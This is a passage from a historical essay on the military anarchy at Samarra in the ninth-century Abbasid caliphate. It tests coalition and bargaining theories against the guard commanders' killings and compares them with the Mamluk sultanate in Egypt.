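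This attempt came closer to success. The letters that reached Musa's camp included notes telling junior officers what the troops in Samarra had asked for and what answer they got. Desertions followed, and Musa then asked only for a province to govern and permission to go there. But al-Muhtadi killed Bayakbak and appeared to favour the Faraghina. The Turks turned on him, and when he died the soldiers lost the only caliph who had signed their demands.

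### A revolt of slaves?

Gordon, writing in 2023, interprets the mutiny as collective action by enslaved and freed men. Slavery had brought them together in one place, far from home, and in his view they had formed a community that could act for itself against commanders with the same origins. He compares their situation with slavery in imperial Rome, early medieval Europe and the American South, with the major difference that the soldiers of Samarra were armed.

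The mutiny of January 870 seems to have been more organised than a riot over pay. Al-Mu'tasim had laid out Samarra so that each officer's men lived among themselves, yet soldiers from different quarters drew up common demands within a day and wrote to the Maghariba asking them to join.

Slavery's part in the mutiny is less clear. Al-Tabari reports demands about pay, promotion, tax and command, but none about freedom or bondage. Any professional army whose officers were robbing it might have made the same demands. Many of the petitioners may never have been slaves. Al-Musta'in had put about two thousand sons of the guard on the payroll by 865, and according to one report "the sons of the Turks" started the trouble in June. Junior officers also seem to have taken part, since the petition of 12 January went out, on Abu al-Qasim's advice, in the name of the "commanders, their deputies, and chiefs"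 of the three districts. Gordon leaves open what information the rank and file were acting on. They may have known that their pay was short without knowing where the money had gone.

### A prince to command the army

The Turks chose a new caliph while al-Muhtadi was still alive. On Tuesday 19 June they swore allegiance to Ahmad, a son of al-Mutawakkil who had been a prisoner in the Jawsaq palace, and he took the title al-Mu'tamid. The commanders' old fear of al-Mutawakkil's sons mattered less now that Bugha al-Sharabi, Wasif and Baghir were dead.

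When Musa reached Samarra on 23 June, al-Mu'tamid gave him a robe of honour. Two weeks later the caliph reinstated al-Mutawakkil's vizier, 'Ubaydallah b. Yahya. In September Musa left for al-Rayy after a public farewell from the caliph. Musa had no equal left in the capital and might have stayed to watch the new caliph, so his departure suggests that he felt reasonably safe.

The most important appointment went to the caliph's brother Abu Ahmad, better known by his later title, al-Muwaffaq. He left Mecca for Samarra in November 870. In January 871 al-Mu'tamid put him in charge of al-Kufa, western Arabia and the Yemen, and in July he added Baghdad, southern Iraq, al-Ahwaz and Fars. Waines notes that Abu Ahmad became commander-in-chief at the beginning of 871 and rebuilt the army with Musa's help.

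Al-Muwaffaq was an unusual Abbasid because the guard had already served under him, at the siege of Baghdad in 865. He was also an unlikely partner for Musa. He had been in the room when his father's killers entered, and a witness had named Musa as one of them. Either al-Muwaffaq did not believe this or he decided he could not risk acting on it.

Waines thinks the anarchy ended because the Turkish leaders now felt more secure in their position in the state. That is convincing, but it doesn't explain why they felt secure. One reason is that the killings since 863 had removed the men they had feared most: Utamish, Baghir, Wasif, Bugha al-Sharabi, Salih and Bayakbak. Nobody as powerful remained to challenge Musa. Musa also did little, so far as the chronicle shows, to hunt down the losers of June 870. Masrur al-Balkhi, who had commanded al-Muhtadi's right wing in the last battle, was al-Muwaffaq's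 leading general within a few years. Yarjukh, who had started that battle on the caliph's side and finished it by capturing him, received Basra and the Tigris districts.

Another reason is that the caliph no longer commanded the army. A commander who wanted more money or a better post now had to deal with al-Muwaffaq, who had troops of his own, and would gain little by killing al-Mu'tamid. Al-Muwaffaq could also mediate between the commanders, as al-Muhtadi never could. His soldiers obeyed him, so he did not need to turn one commander against another to get rid of either. When al-Mu'tamid took the eastern provinces from Musa and gave them to his brother al-Muwaffaq, Musa did not rebel and nobody was killed. In the 860s, a commander who lost that much would have had good reason to fear for his life.

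The war against the Zanj also helped. The Zanj were East Africans, many of them slaves who worked the land around Basra, and in 869 a man named 'Ali b. Muhammad led them in revolt. The war took the commanders out of Samarra and gave them an enemy who threatened everyone. In early 872 al-Muwaffaq marched south with Muflih, Musa's old lieutenant. Al-Tabari watched them pass through Baghdad and heard old men say they had never seen a caliph's army so large or so well equipped. An arrow killed Muflih in April and the army fell back, but the defeat did not set off a coup.

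Having a common enemy in the Zanj seems to have kept the commanders cooperating once they had a leader they could all accept, but it did not make them cooperate in the first place. The Zanj had been winning battles since the autumn of 869, and during the next nine months the guard still killed Salih, Muhammad b. Bugha, Bayakbak and a caliph, or stood by while others did.

The new arrangement passed its hardest test in 876, when Ya'qub b. al-Layth, a coppersmith who had made himself ruler of much of Iran, marched on Baghdad. Al-Mu'tamid went out with the army, while al-Muwaffaq held the centre, Musa the right and Masrur the left. Many of Ya'qub's soldiers lost the will to fight when they saw that the caliph himself was there, so al-Mu'tamid had military value even as a figurehead. Ya'qub escaped with three arrow wounds.

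### Who won

The soldiers' boldest demand was met in a sense, because a brother of the caliph now commanded the army, but a new caliph had appointed him months after the petitioners went home. They made less progress on their other demands. In 871 the troops facing the Zanj went unpaid because the officer in charge of al-Ahwaz withheld the revenue meant to cover their pay. In 875 Musa, whose wealth the soldiers had wanted investigated, received Egypt, Syria, Armenia and other western lands to govern as deputy to the caliph's young son Ja'far. In 876 the government confiscated the estates of Abu al-Saj, a general who had gone over to Ya'qub, and gave them to Masrur as land grants.

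The settlement was a recovery for the dynasty. An Abbasid prince, al-Muwaffaq, led the armies, al-Mutawakkil's vizier was back in office, and al-Mu'tamid died on the throne. It was also a victory for Musa's faction, because Musa outlived his rivals. These outcomes were compatible because al-Muwaffaq needed Musa's soldiers, and Musa needed someone other soldiers would obey. After Musa died in 877, his son Ahmad was among the officers the caliph honoured.

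Al-Mu'tamid gained the least from the settlement, which returned power to the Abbasid family but not to the caliph. In 875 he named Ja'far as his heir, with al-Muwaffaq next in line, or first if Ja'far was still too young when the caliph died. In 878 he imprisoned Sulayman b. Wahb and chose his own vizier. Al-Muwaffaq brought an army up from Baghdad, and the brothers camped on opposite sides of the Tigris and exchanged messages. Then the caliph handed out robes of honour, his brother's troops crossed the river, Sulayman left prison and the new vizier fled. Ten years earlier, such a quarrel would probably have ended with the caliph's deposition. In 882 al-Mu'tamid tried to escape to Egypt, but officers loyal to his brother brought him back.

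### What the decade cost

The most obvious damage from the fighting at Samarra was the loss of al-Rayy. Musa had been holding northern Iran against al-Hasan b. Zayd, a descendant of the Prophet's son-in-law 'Ali, but he marched home at the end of 869 to deal with Salih. Al-Hasan's army took al-Rayy in August 870.

The government suffered other losses around the same time. As the Zanj revolt spread, it sent an officer named Ju'lan, who dug a trench near the rebels and stayed there for six months. The Zanj burned the port of al-Ubulla on 28 June 870, eleven days after the guard defeated al-Muhtadi. They took the city of al-Ahwaz in August. In September 871 they stormed Basra, where their commander let the inhabitants gather under a promise of safety and then had them killed. In 878 they sacked Wasit, about halfway between Basra and Baghdad.

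*What Is a "Slave Revolt"?* describes a rebel state in all but name that held off the caliph's armies for fourteen years. Scholars still disagree about how many of the rebels were slaves. According to the University of Toronto's *Zanj Revolt in the Abbasid Caliphate*, the rebels used the marshes for guerrilla warfare, and the government crushed them only when it committed a large share of its army and resources. Al-Muwaffaq took their capital in 882, and their leader died in 883.

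The caliphs lost Egypt more quietly. Gordon has traced how the commanders of the guard built up patronage in the provinces, above all in Egypt. Bayakbak was its governor in 868 and sent Ahmad b. Tulun as his deputy. When al-Muhtadi killed Bayakbak two years later, Ibn Tulun stayed and kept more and more of the revenue for himself. Egypt was therefore largely beyond Musa's control when the caliph assigned it to him in 875. Ibn Tulun occupied Syria in 878, and his family ruled Egypt until 905.

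Further east, a local strongman killed the governor of Fars in 870 and took the province. Ya'qub seized Khurasan from the Tahirids in 873, ending the rule of a family that had supported the caliphs for half a century. In Syria, before Ibn Tulun arrived, the governor 'Isa b. al-Shaykh had seized 700,000 dinars of Egyptian tax money on its way to Iraq. The government persuaded him to leave by offering him Armenia.

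Waines is surely right that a government paralysed by its own soldiers gave provincial rebels their chance to revolt. State order therefore broke down further after the killings at Samarra had stopped, and each lost province left less money for the army that was supposed to retake it. But the guard did not cause all of this. Ya'qub was an able conqueror who had started far from Samarra, and the Tahirids were already quarrelling among themselves.

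Al-Muwaffaq died in 891. His son al-Mu'tadid pushed Ja'far aside and succeeded al-Mu'tamid in the autumn of 892, the year the court returned to Baghdad after fifty-six years at Samarra. The military dominated the caliphate again in the tenth century. Soldiers killed the caliph al-Muqtadir in 932, generals ran the government from 936, and the Buyids, a family of commanders from northern Iran, occupied Baghdad in 945.

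## Why the guard could not hold together

In 862 the commanders of the guard chose the caliph, held the best estates and had first claim on provincial revenue. Eight years later most of them were dead and the empire was losing territory. Historians have traced this to the soldiers' dependence on pay, the rivalry between the commanders' households and the kind of army al-Mu'tasim created. Two theories from economics and political science address the narrower question of why the commanders did not share their wealth and power, when they had so much of both.

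### An army that lived on pay

Hugh Kennedy's *The Decline and Fall of the First Muslim Empire* (2004) treats money as central. Earlier caliphs had paid their armies too, he points out, but the soldiers of the guard had nothing else to live on. They had no tribe in the old Islamic lands, no inherited property and no relatives to support them through a bad year. They could not tolerate a government that failed to pay them or looked as if it might dismiss them, so even a brief shortage of cash soon became a political crisis.

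This explanation fits much of the violence. Unpaid soldiers killed Utamish in 863 and Wasif in 867, and they helped bring down al-Mu'tazz in 869. It fits the murder of al-Mutawakkil badly, because the commanders who planned it had estates, and their quarrel was about Wasif's land and the succession. It also doesn't explain why the guard split, because soldiers left unpaid by the same treasury have good reason to unite, as the rank and file briefly did in January 870.

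In 863 the provinces were still sending money, but Utamish and the palace took most of it, so the soldiers went short that year even though revenue had not collapsed. When al-Mu'tazz fell because he could not pay the troops, his mother had a hidden fortune. The fighting also partly caused the shortage, if Waines is right that the paralysis at Samarra gave provincial rebels an opportunity to revolt.

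Kennedy also describes how the Abbasid family lost power, which helps explain why nobody stopped the commanders' feuds. Under the early Abbasids, the caliph's uncles, brothers and cousins governed provinces and led campaigns against the Byzantines, and great families from Basra and Kufa also held high office. From al-Ma'mun's reign onwards, the princes lost the governorships. Most of them lived in the palaces, without followers or experience, until someone wanted to make one of them caliph. Al-Muwaffaq was the notable exception. When two commanders fell out in the 860s, there was hardly anyone with his own troops and standing whom both might have accepted as a judge.

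### Households and heirs

According to Gordon, land grants and offices gave the leading Turks a social and political hierarchy on top of their military ranks. These men also built patronage networks in the cities of Iraq and in the provinces, so when a commander lost his post, many people who depended on him could suffer too. That is why Dulayl, Bugha al-Sharabi's secretary, feared for his life in 865 when Bugha's posts were in danger.

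By the late 860s the sons of the first commanders had inherited some of these followings, which explains why killing a commander did so little to weaken his faction. Soldiers killed Wasif in 867, and within two years his son Salih was strong enough to depose a caliph. The heirs also fought each other, and Musa b. Bugha's men hunted Salih down. The publisher's cover description of Saliba's translation of al-Tabari, which says the generals created a dynasty parallel to that of the caliphs, therefore makes them sound more united than they were.

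Still, the commanders' followings were less solid than this suggests. In 865 some of Wasif's and Bugha's own officers helped to besiege them in Baghdad, and Salih lost most of his men in a single day in December 869. Commanders also had quarters, clients and rivals under al-Wathiq, before the killings began, apparently without fighting one another in the streets. Most armies with factions do not go on to murder their own generals, so patronage can show where the guard was likely to split but does not by itself explain the killings.

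### An army without a cause

Crone's *Slaves on Horses* suggests a different weakness, though its narrative stops in about 842, so applying her argument to the 860s means extending it. If rulers bought soldiers to make up for a lack of legitimacy, as she thought, those soldiers had no cause of their own. They served a master, and once he died their remaining loyalties were to their pay, their officers and each other.

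The commanders' behaviour fits this quite well. They changed caliphs repeatedly, but no commander is known to have proposed a new doctrine or a new form of government. A follower of Wasif and a follower of Bugha had no shared belief to keep them together when their interests diverged.

A shared cause might not have saved the guard. The Abbasids had come to power at the head of a religious movement, and within a few years al-Mansur killed Abu Muslim, the general who had done most to win it for them. The rank and file of 870 wanted an honest payroll and an army answerable to the caliph, which was something like a cause, but they fell out over it in three days.

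None of this explains why the commanders could not agree on how to divide the revenue. In 863, Utamish could have given Wasif and Bugha a large part of it and still been one of the richest men in the empire.

### Who can safely expel whom

One answer is that no division would have lasted, because the men who made it could always make another that included fewer people. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model this problem in their 2006 paper *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. They did not design the model for Samarra, so applying it to the guard is an experiment. The power figures below are invented, because nobody can measure the power of a ninth-century commander.

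Each member of a ruling group has a fixed amount of power, which stands for troops, money and anything else that counts in a fight. In the simplest version of the model, any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, who lose everything. The survivors can then be expelled in the same way by those who hold more than half of the remaining power, and no promise to stop is binding. Members want above all to be in the group that remains at the end, and then to have as large a share as possible, which means they want the other remaining members to have as little power as possible.

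A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it both can expel the rest and would itself survive afterwards.

Suppose a group has four members, each named for his power: Three, Four, Five and Ten. Their total power is 22, so a majority needs more than 11. Ten cannot rule alone, and nobody should help him, because even in a group with Four and Five he would have 10 of the 19, enough to expel them both. Three, Four and Five have 12 between them, so together they can expel Ten.

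It looks as if they would then turn on each other. Their total is 12, and any two of them can expel the third.

| Pair that expels the third member | Power of the pair | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Three and Four | 7 of 12 | Four has more than half of 7 and expels Three |
| Three and Five | 8 of 12 | Five has more than half of 8 and expels Three |
| Four and Five | 9 of 12 | Five has more than half of 9 and expels Four |

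In every pair, the stronger member would remove the weaker one next, so the weaker one refuses to join. The three stay together even though they have no loyalty to each other. The key insight for Acemoglu and colleagues is that a coalition lasts because the smaller coalitions that could replace it would not last.

Such a balance breaks easily. If Four dies, Five has 5 of the remaining 8 and expels Three. If Five acquires a rich province that raises his power above 7, he can expel Three and Four together. The balance also breaks if a commander with a power of 6 comes back from the frontier. Any three of the four can then expel the fourth and stay together afterwards, so one of them will be expelled. In the model, the other three expel Six because they get larger shares without him.

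### The coalition model at Samarra

The events of 861 to 863 seem to fit the example. Al-Mutawakkil was stronger than any single commander, and several weaker men combined to kill him. In June 862 three commanders, Bugha the Elder, Bugha al-Sharabi and Utamish, had the final say over the new caliph. Bugha the Elder died that August, and ten months later Utamish was dead as well. Bugha the Elder could be read as Four, the player whose death from fever leads to another player's death.

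But the match depends on who counts as a member. Musa b. Bugha had inherited his father's offices, though probably not his authority, and Wasif had returned from the frontier. Because we could count three members or four, and have no way to measure their strength, we could make almost any killing fit.

A more specific prediction fits Samarra poorly. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that two-person coalitions are generally not self-enforcing under simple majority rule, because the stronger member can expel the weaker unless the two are exactly equal. Three-person juntas should therefore be more common. Yet Wasif and Bugha al-Sharabi dominated the government together from June 863 until early 865. They went through the siege of Baghdad together, and neither is known to have moved against the other before soldiers killed Wasif in 867. By the same logic, the weaker of the two should have welcomed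 Baghir as a counterweight when he began to rise in 865, but they killed him together.

The model probably leaves something out. It assumes that a majority can expel a minority without losses, but a commander in Samarra who tried to kill a near equal might well have died in the attempt, and if he succeeded he would have had to deal with the victim's sons and soldiers. Counting the caliph al-Musta'in as a third member could also make the model fit, but adding a member whenever its prediction fails would make it impossible to refute.

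Bayakbak's reported reaction to al-Muhtadi's letter in June 870 fits much better. If he told Musa that the caliph might turn on him next, he reasoned like the weaker partner in the table who refuses to join. But the evidence for that conversation is weak, and Bayakbak had been less cautious a year earlier, when he helped Salih depose al-Mu'tazz.

Salih's loss of his army points to a deeper problem with the model, which starts from fixed amounts of power. A commander at Samarra had power partly because soldiers expected him to win, and they left when they stopped expecting it. A coalition can hardly be in balance if its members' strength changes that quickly.

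### Why they did not make a deal

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the losses that fighting causes, which the coalition model leaves out. Fearon wrote about states, so applying his argument to commanders is again a borrowing. War brings losses to both sides, and both know this beforehand, so they would do better to agree to whatever result a war would produce and avoid the fighting. Fearon therefore tries to explain why they fight anyway.

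In his example, two people can divide $100 if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, which is $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

More generally, suppose that side A would win with probability p, and that fighting would cause losses of c_A to side A and c_B to side B, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides would rather accept any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B than fight. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, so larger losses from fighting leave more room for agreement. Fearon assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

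Losses from a war make leaders more willing to settle only when the leaders bear them. In 865 the villagers north of Baghdad lost their harvest, but they had no say in the war. If a fight costs each leader only $5 because others bear the rest, the range of splits both would accept shrinks from $30–$70 to $45–$55. The narrower range makes agreement harder, but both leaders would still prefer some splits to fighting. Fearon considers cases where leaders escape the losses very important in practice, although he sets them aside in his own analysis.

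One obstacle to finding it is private information. If both people in the example are sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. They could compare what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating his strength, so neither can simply believe the other. Sometimes a side also needs to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If Japan had explained its plans to change Russian minds, it would have spoiled those plans.

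The plotters of December 861 were in much the same position. If Wasif had told al-Mutawakkil that armed men would come in through the river door unless Wasif got his estates back, the caliph would have locked it. Al-Muhtadi might have backed down before his last battle if he had known that the Turks on his side would desert.

### Promises that nobody could rely on

The other obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later. Fearon compares the simplest kind to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, and a reputation for keeping one's word doesn't help much because the victim can't retaliate.

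Suppose that whoever strikes first wins nine times out of ten. If the prize is $100 and attacking costs $20, a surprise attack is worth $70 on average to either man. Each needs at least that much to stay peaceful, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both.

Fearon doubts that this often explains wars between states, because even the leaders of 1914, who put great weight on attacking first, had lived for years with the same weapons and the same temptation. It explains palace violence better, because a state usually survives the first day of a war, while a commander could lose everything in a day, as Baghir did when Wasif and Bugha lured him into a bath-house.

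Another commitment problem arises when power is about to shift. Imagine two commanders who will divide 100 dinars next year and cannot pay each other before then. The older commander would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight today, but by next year his rival will have a new province and that chance will have fallen to 20 per cent. A fight would cost each of them 20 dinars.

- If the older man fights now, he can expect 50 dinars and his rival 10.
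- If he waits, his rival can expect 60 from a fight next year and will not settle for less. The older man gets 40 at most.

So he attacks now. Both men would be better off agreeing today on 60 for the older man and 40 for his rival, but the rival would break that agreement next year. Attacking is better than waiting for the older man whenever the shift in power is worth more than the two men's combined costs. Here the shift is worth 50 dinars and the costs total only 40. If his chance fell only to 40 per cent, the shift would be worth 30, and a deal would be possible.

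In Fearon's own version the prize comes round again every year and the rising side can make concessions in the meantime. Let p₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from next year onwards, c the declining side's cost of war, and δ the value today of a dinar next year, a number between 0 and 1. The declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

If the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8, δ is 0.9, and a war costs the declining side a full year's revenue, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01. Fighting now is worth about six years' revenue to the declining side, while waiting is worth less than two, even if the rival hands over all of this year's revenue. The cost of one fight matters little when the winner will control the treasury for years.

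### The promises of 861, 865 and 870

Al-Mutawakkil's commanders faced a shift of this kind, because their best chance depended on an heir whom he was about to replace. The caliph would presumably have let Wasif keep his land rather than die. But after what had happened to Itakh, Wasif had little reason to believe the caliph's assurances. Giving up the estates was also risky, because Wasif would have had less money to keep followers and been less able to resist the next seizure. Fearon describes how Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

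The plotters dealt with the same problem among themselves by taking Wasif's sons along. Later commanders tried oaths and marriages, but a marriage alliance with Salih did not save Bugha al-Sharabi.

The killing of Utamish in 863 offers much less support. He seems to have kept the money and failed to pay soldiers who were close enough to attack him quickly. The simplest explanation is that he was greedy and careless. There is no sign that he offered Wasif and Bugha a share and they refused it because they couldn't trust him.

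The commitment problem is easiest to see in February 865, when the Turkish delegation asked al-Musta'in to return from Baghdad. Both sides wanted roughly the same thing, a caliph who reigned and an army that got paid. But the soldiers could not make him pay them while he was in Baghdad, and he could not have stopped them from killing him in Samarra, as they had killed al-Mutawakkil. Neither city solved both problems, and the soldiers chose another caliph.

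A month later the governor of Baghdad offered to make al-Mu'tazz heir to al-Musta'in. This was a sensible way to share a throne that only one man could hold at a time. Fearon thought such indivisible prizes might occasionally explain a war, though he found this less convincing than his other two explanations. Robert Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, and al-Mu'tazz's case supports him. The rivals could have taken turns on the throne, but the second man would have had to trust the first to let him succeed. Al-Mu'tazz had been an heir before, and in 862 his brother and the commanders had made him sign away his claim.

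The settlement of January 866 seems to conflict with this account, since nobody could trust a promise in February 865. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon acknowledges the same difficulty with long wars in general, because many that are attributed to a lack of trust end in negotiated settlements. At Baghdad, the governor had changed sides, and al-Musta'in signed because he had no army left. Al-Mu'tazz had him killed in October and soon began to work against the commanders as well.

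In January 870 Salih stayed in hiding despite the offer of safe conduct, and he may well have been right to. But in June Muhammad b. Bugha trusted al-Muhtadi's promise of safety, returned, and was killed. People at Samarra kept trusting promises despite good reason not to, and a theory that assumes everyone foresees betrayal cannot explain Muhammad's decision to return.

### Misjudgement, revenge and soldiers without orders

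Like Muhammad, Wasif and Bugha miscalculated. They knew how popular Baghir was but still expected his death to end the riot. Fearon would call this bounded rationality, meaning that people reason badly from facts they already have. It wasn't private information in his sense, because nobody had hidden anything from them. He thinks bounded rationality may be a more important source of wrong estimates than secrets about military strength. If most of the killings at Samarra were blunders of this kind, the bargaining model would explain few of them.

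Revenge would also count against it, because the argument that a deal always exists assumes that nobody values fighting for its own sake. Muflih had sworn to avenge Bugha al-Sharabi, and Musa's men presented Salih's death as a punishment for killing the caliph. But Musa was also getting rid of his chief rival, so it is hard to say how much the dead caliph mattered to him. The best test is al-Muwaffaq, whose interests conflicted with revenge. He worked for years with Musa, whom a witness had named among his father's killers. This suggests that commanders and princes could put revenge aside when they had something to gain.

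The most serious difficulty for both models is that they treat a faction as if it were one person. Ordinary soldiers with their own grievances killed Utamish in 863, drove Wasif and Bugha out of Samarra in 865 and fought al-Muhtadi in 870 while Musa was elsewhere. A commander could not make a reliable deal if his men might wreck it. Musa pleaded in 869 that he could not safely turn his troops back. This is arguably also a commitment problem, since Musa could not bind his soldiers, but explaining it requires a theory of what soldiers want and how they organise, which neither model provides.

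Fearon anticipates another objection. States have always kept secrets from one another without any higher authority to restrain them, so these facts alone cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. Samarra had such an authority at some times but not others. Until 861 a caliph could remove a dangerous commander, and from 871 al-Muwaffaq had the troops to do the same. The worst fighting among the commanders came between those dates. They had brought this on themselves in 862 by choosing a caliph too weak to threaten them. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a similar trade-off among dictators, who protect themselves from coups by giving loyalists jobs that require competence, but govern worse as a result.

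A stronger caliph would not necessarily have made the commanders safer, though. Al-Mutawakkil had the power to punish them, and they killed him because he had started to use it. Al-Muwaffaq had much the same power, but Musa kept his life and his command after losing the eastern provinces to him.

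## Why slave soldiers in Egypt kept power for 267 years

The killing at Samarra stopped after an Abbasid prince took command of the army. Four centuries later in Egypt, other slave soldiers, the Mamluks, killed their ruler and went on to kill many of their own leaders, but the old dynasty never regained power. The Mamluks ruled until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517. Their record is a test of whether a ruling group that keeps fighting itself must lose power.

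The first Mamluk rulers came from the regiments of the Ayyubid sultan al-Salih Ayyub. In 1250 the Mamluks killed his son and successor, Turanshah, much as the Turks at Samarra had killed a son of their guard's founder, al-Mu'tasim. They gave the throne to al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr. According to a UEN Pressbooks textbook, tradition has it that the Abbasid caliph refused to recognise her. The Mamluks then installed one of their own officers, Aybak, who married her.

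### How many sultans there were

The Mamluks are often said to have had 47 sultans, with an average reign of 5.7 years. That average is 267 years divided by 47, so it depends on an accurate count. Humphreys (2005), in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*, refers to sixty-one men and one woman who held the office, which would lower the average to 4.3 years.

Part of the gap may come from counting reigns as if they were people, because some sultans lost the throne and won it back. Seshat, a database of past societies, seems to have done this with the family of the sultan Qalawun, listing seventeen different descendants of his as sultans between 1290 and 1382. *The Sons of al-Nāṣir Muḥammad and the Politics of Puppets* (Bauden 2009) lists twelve after 1341: eight sons, two grandsons and two great-grandsons of Qalawun's son al-Nasir Muhammad. Adding al-Nasir Muhammad and his brother Khalil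 makes fourteen people. But al-Nasir Muhammad reigned three times and his son Hasan twice, so there were seventeen reigns. Humphreys also begins the Mamluk period in 1238, twelve years before Turanshah's death, and may have included some Ayyubids. These counts can't narrow the average reign much beyond a range of four to six years.

The sultans' reigns varied widely in length. Al-Nasir Muhammad's third reign lasted 31 years. Twelve of his descendants ruled over the next 41 years, and two of them, Hasan and Sha'ban, held the throne for about 25 of those years. The other ten reigned for an average of little more than a year and a half. At Samarra, the four caliphs who came to power between the murder of al-Mutawakkil and the accession of al-Mu'tamid reigned for an average of just over two years. Most of the Egyptian sultans of 1341–1382 were therefore no safer on the throne than the caliphs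 of the anarchy, yet the Mamluks ruled for another 135 years.

### Three kinds of stability

The length of reigns mainly shows how secure leading men were personally. It is weak evidence about group control (the soldiers' hold over their former masters) or state order. Samarra and Cairo seem to differ most in group control.

| | Samarra, 861–870 | Cairo, 1250–1517 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal security | Very low: six of the eight leading commanders died violently | Low for most of the period: rivals had at least eight sultans killed |
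| Group control | Kept during the killings, then shared with an Abbasid prince from 871 | Kept until a foreign army conquered the country |
| State order | Poor: the government lost al-Rayy and could not contain the Zanj revolt | Uneven: long-lasting borders, but periods of severe disorder |

The scores for personal security are not quite comparable, because one covers commanders and the other covers rulers, whose position was more dangerous. But Mamluk politics was certainly violent. Humphreys calls it "a truly Hobbesian world", in which the losers were often killed. Rivals had killed Aybak by 1257, and Qutuz was killed by his own rivals in 1260, the year after he took the throne.

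State order is harder to score over so long a period. Humphreys credits the Mamluks with famously durable borders and a powerful, if unruly, army. But he also describes 1341 to 1382 as a breakdown of the established political system, and the reign of Faraj (1399–1412) as a time of disease, currency collapse and constant infighting, during which the conqueror Timur invaded Syria. Soldiers mutinied when their pay did not arrive, as soldiers had at Samarra, and civilians often suffered as a result. Seshat describes economic collapse and disorder in the last decades before the Ottoman conquest.

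The Mamluk order survived the Ottoman conquest that ended the sultanate. Pipes writes in *Mamluk Survival in Ottoman Egypt* that an observer in 1517 would have assumed the Ottomans had destroyed the order.

### What the Mamluks had and the guard lacked

A Mamluk could become sultan, whereas the commanders at Samarra needed a figurehead caliph. By 1250 Muslims were used to sultans who ruled by force of arms and were not descended from the Prophet's family. A soldier who became sultan could have both command of the troops and the authority to settle quarrels among his officers, a combination al-Muwaffaq also had after 870. But every ambitious officer now had a reason to want the sultan dead.

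The Mamluks spent decades without this advantage, so it may not be the main reason they lasted. Bauden notes that historians generally describe the sultans of 1341–1382 as puppets whom the amirs, the senior officers, enthroned as they wished. That is close to the arrangement at Samarra, yet the Mamluks stayed in power. They were also able to end the arrangement. In 1382 an officer named Barquq took the throne himself, and after a long struggle his successors restored the sultan's authority.

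The Mamluks also chose their own recruits. According to Pipes, they kept importing slaves for the army after 1250, and the most able rose to high posts at court and in the provinces. When one officer killed another, men with the same background and training were available to take the dead man's place, so the group could lose many members without running out.

At Samarra, sons such as Salih and Musa b. Bugha inherited their fathers' followers or offices and then fought each other. The Mamluks in principle kept their sons out of the corps, which should have made it harder for a dead officer's family to carry on his feuds. But Qalawun's family held the throne for most of a century, and some historians now strongly criticise the older view that power among the Mamluks lasted only one generation.

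Revenue may have mattered as much as recruitment. The sultans paid their soldiers with *iqta'*, which Seshat describes as allotments of land along with the right to their taxes. A soldier with a grant did not have to wait for distant governors to send money to the capital. The guard's commanders at Samarra had land grants too, but these took revenue from the treasury that paid their men. In Egypt the grants were a regular way of paying the army, so it is less clear that officers gained at their men's expense.

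The political scientist Lisa Blaydes treats Mamluk land as a common resource that a ruling group controlled together, an arrangement weakened by individual members' desire for property of their own. She compares them with the middle-ranking Soviet officials who, in Steven Solnick's account, stole assets from the state they worked for. As the state's revenue shrank, Egypt became vulnerable to invasion. If this is right, the ban on sons may have both helped and harmed the Mamluks. It limited the number of heirs to military power, but it also gave an officer who could not leave his post to his son a strong reason to turn public land into private wealth that his son could inherit.

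Fear of invasion may also have helped the Mamluks keep power, by discouraging them from letting a quarrel destroy the army. Humphreys thinks they were right to see themselves as permanently under threat, and calls their sultanate the model of a fortress state. But the threat did not stop them from killing one another. Qutuz's own officers killed him in 1260, the same year he led them to victory over the Mongols. The Zanj revolt likewise did not stop the killing at Samarra in 870.

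### Slave armies and the length of reigns

Comparing two cities cannot show whether slave armies usually make rulers less secure. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, studied this question using data on monarchs in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. They measured political stability by the length of each ruler's reign and compared how it changed over time in the two regions. Their references include handbooks listing the rulers of hundreds of dynasties and statistical work on dating breaks in trends.

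They found that reigns in the two regions were of similar length in the eighth century. According to Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept*, a blog post whose author admires the study, this remained true until some time in the tenth century. After that, European kings began to reign longer than Muslim rulers, partly because they became less likely to lose their thrones to a revolt or coup.

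Blaydes and Chaney explain the difference by how rulers raised armies. European kings who could not collect enough tax to pay soldiers had to rely on great landholders, who brought their own equipment and followers. The landholders could demand something in return, and over time they gained some power to restrain the king. A sultan who imported slave soldiers needed local landholders less, so they had less to bargain with. Blaydes and Chaney suggest that this may be why the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the king, happened in England and not in Egypt.

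This bears on the commitment problem at Samarra. Barons who can hold a king to his promises have less reason to kill him before he breaks them, but Wasif had no court or assembly that could have stopped the caliph from taking his estates.

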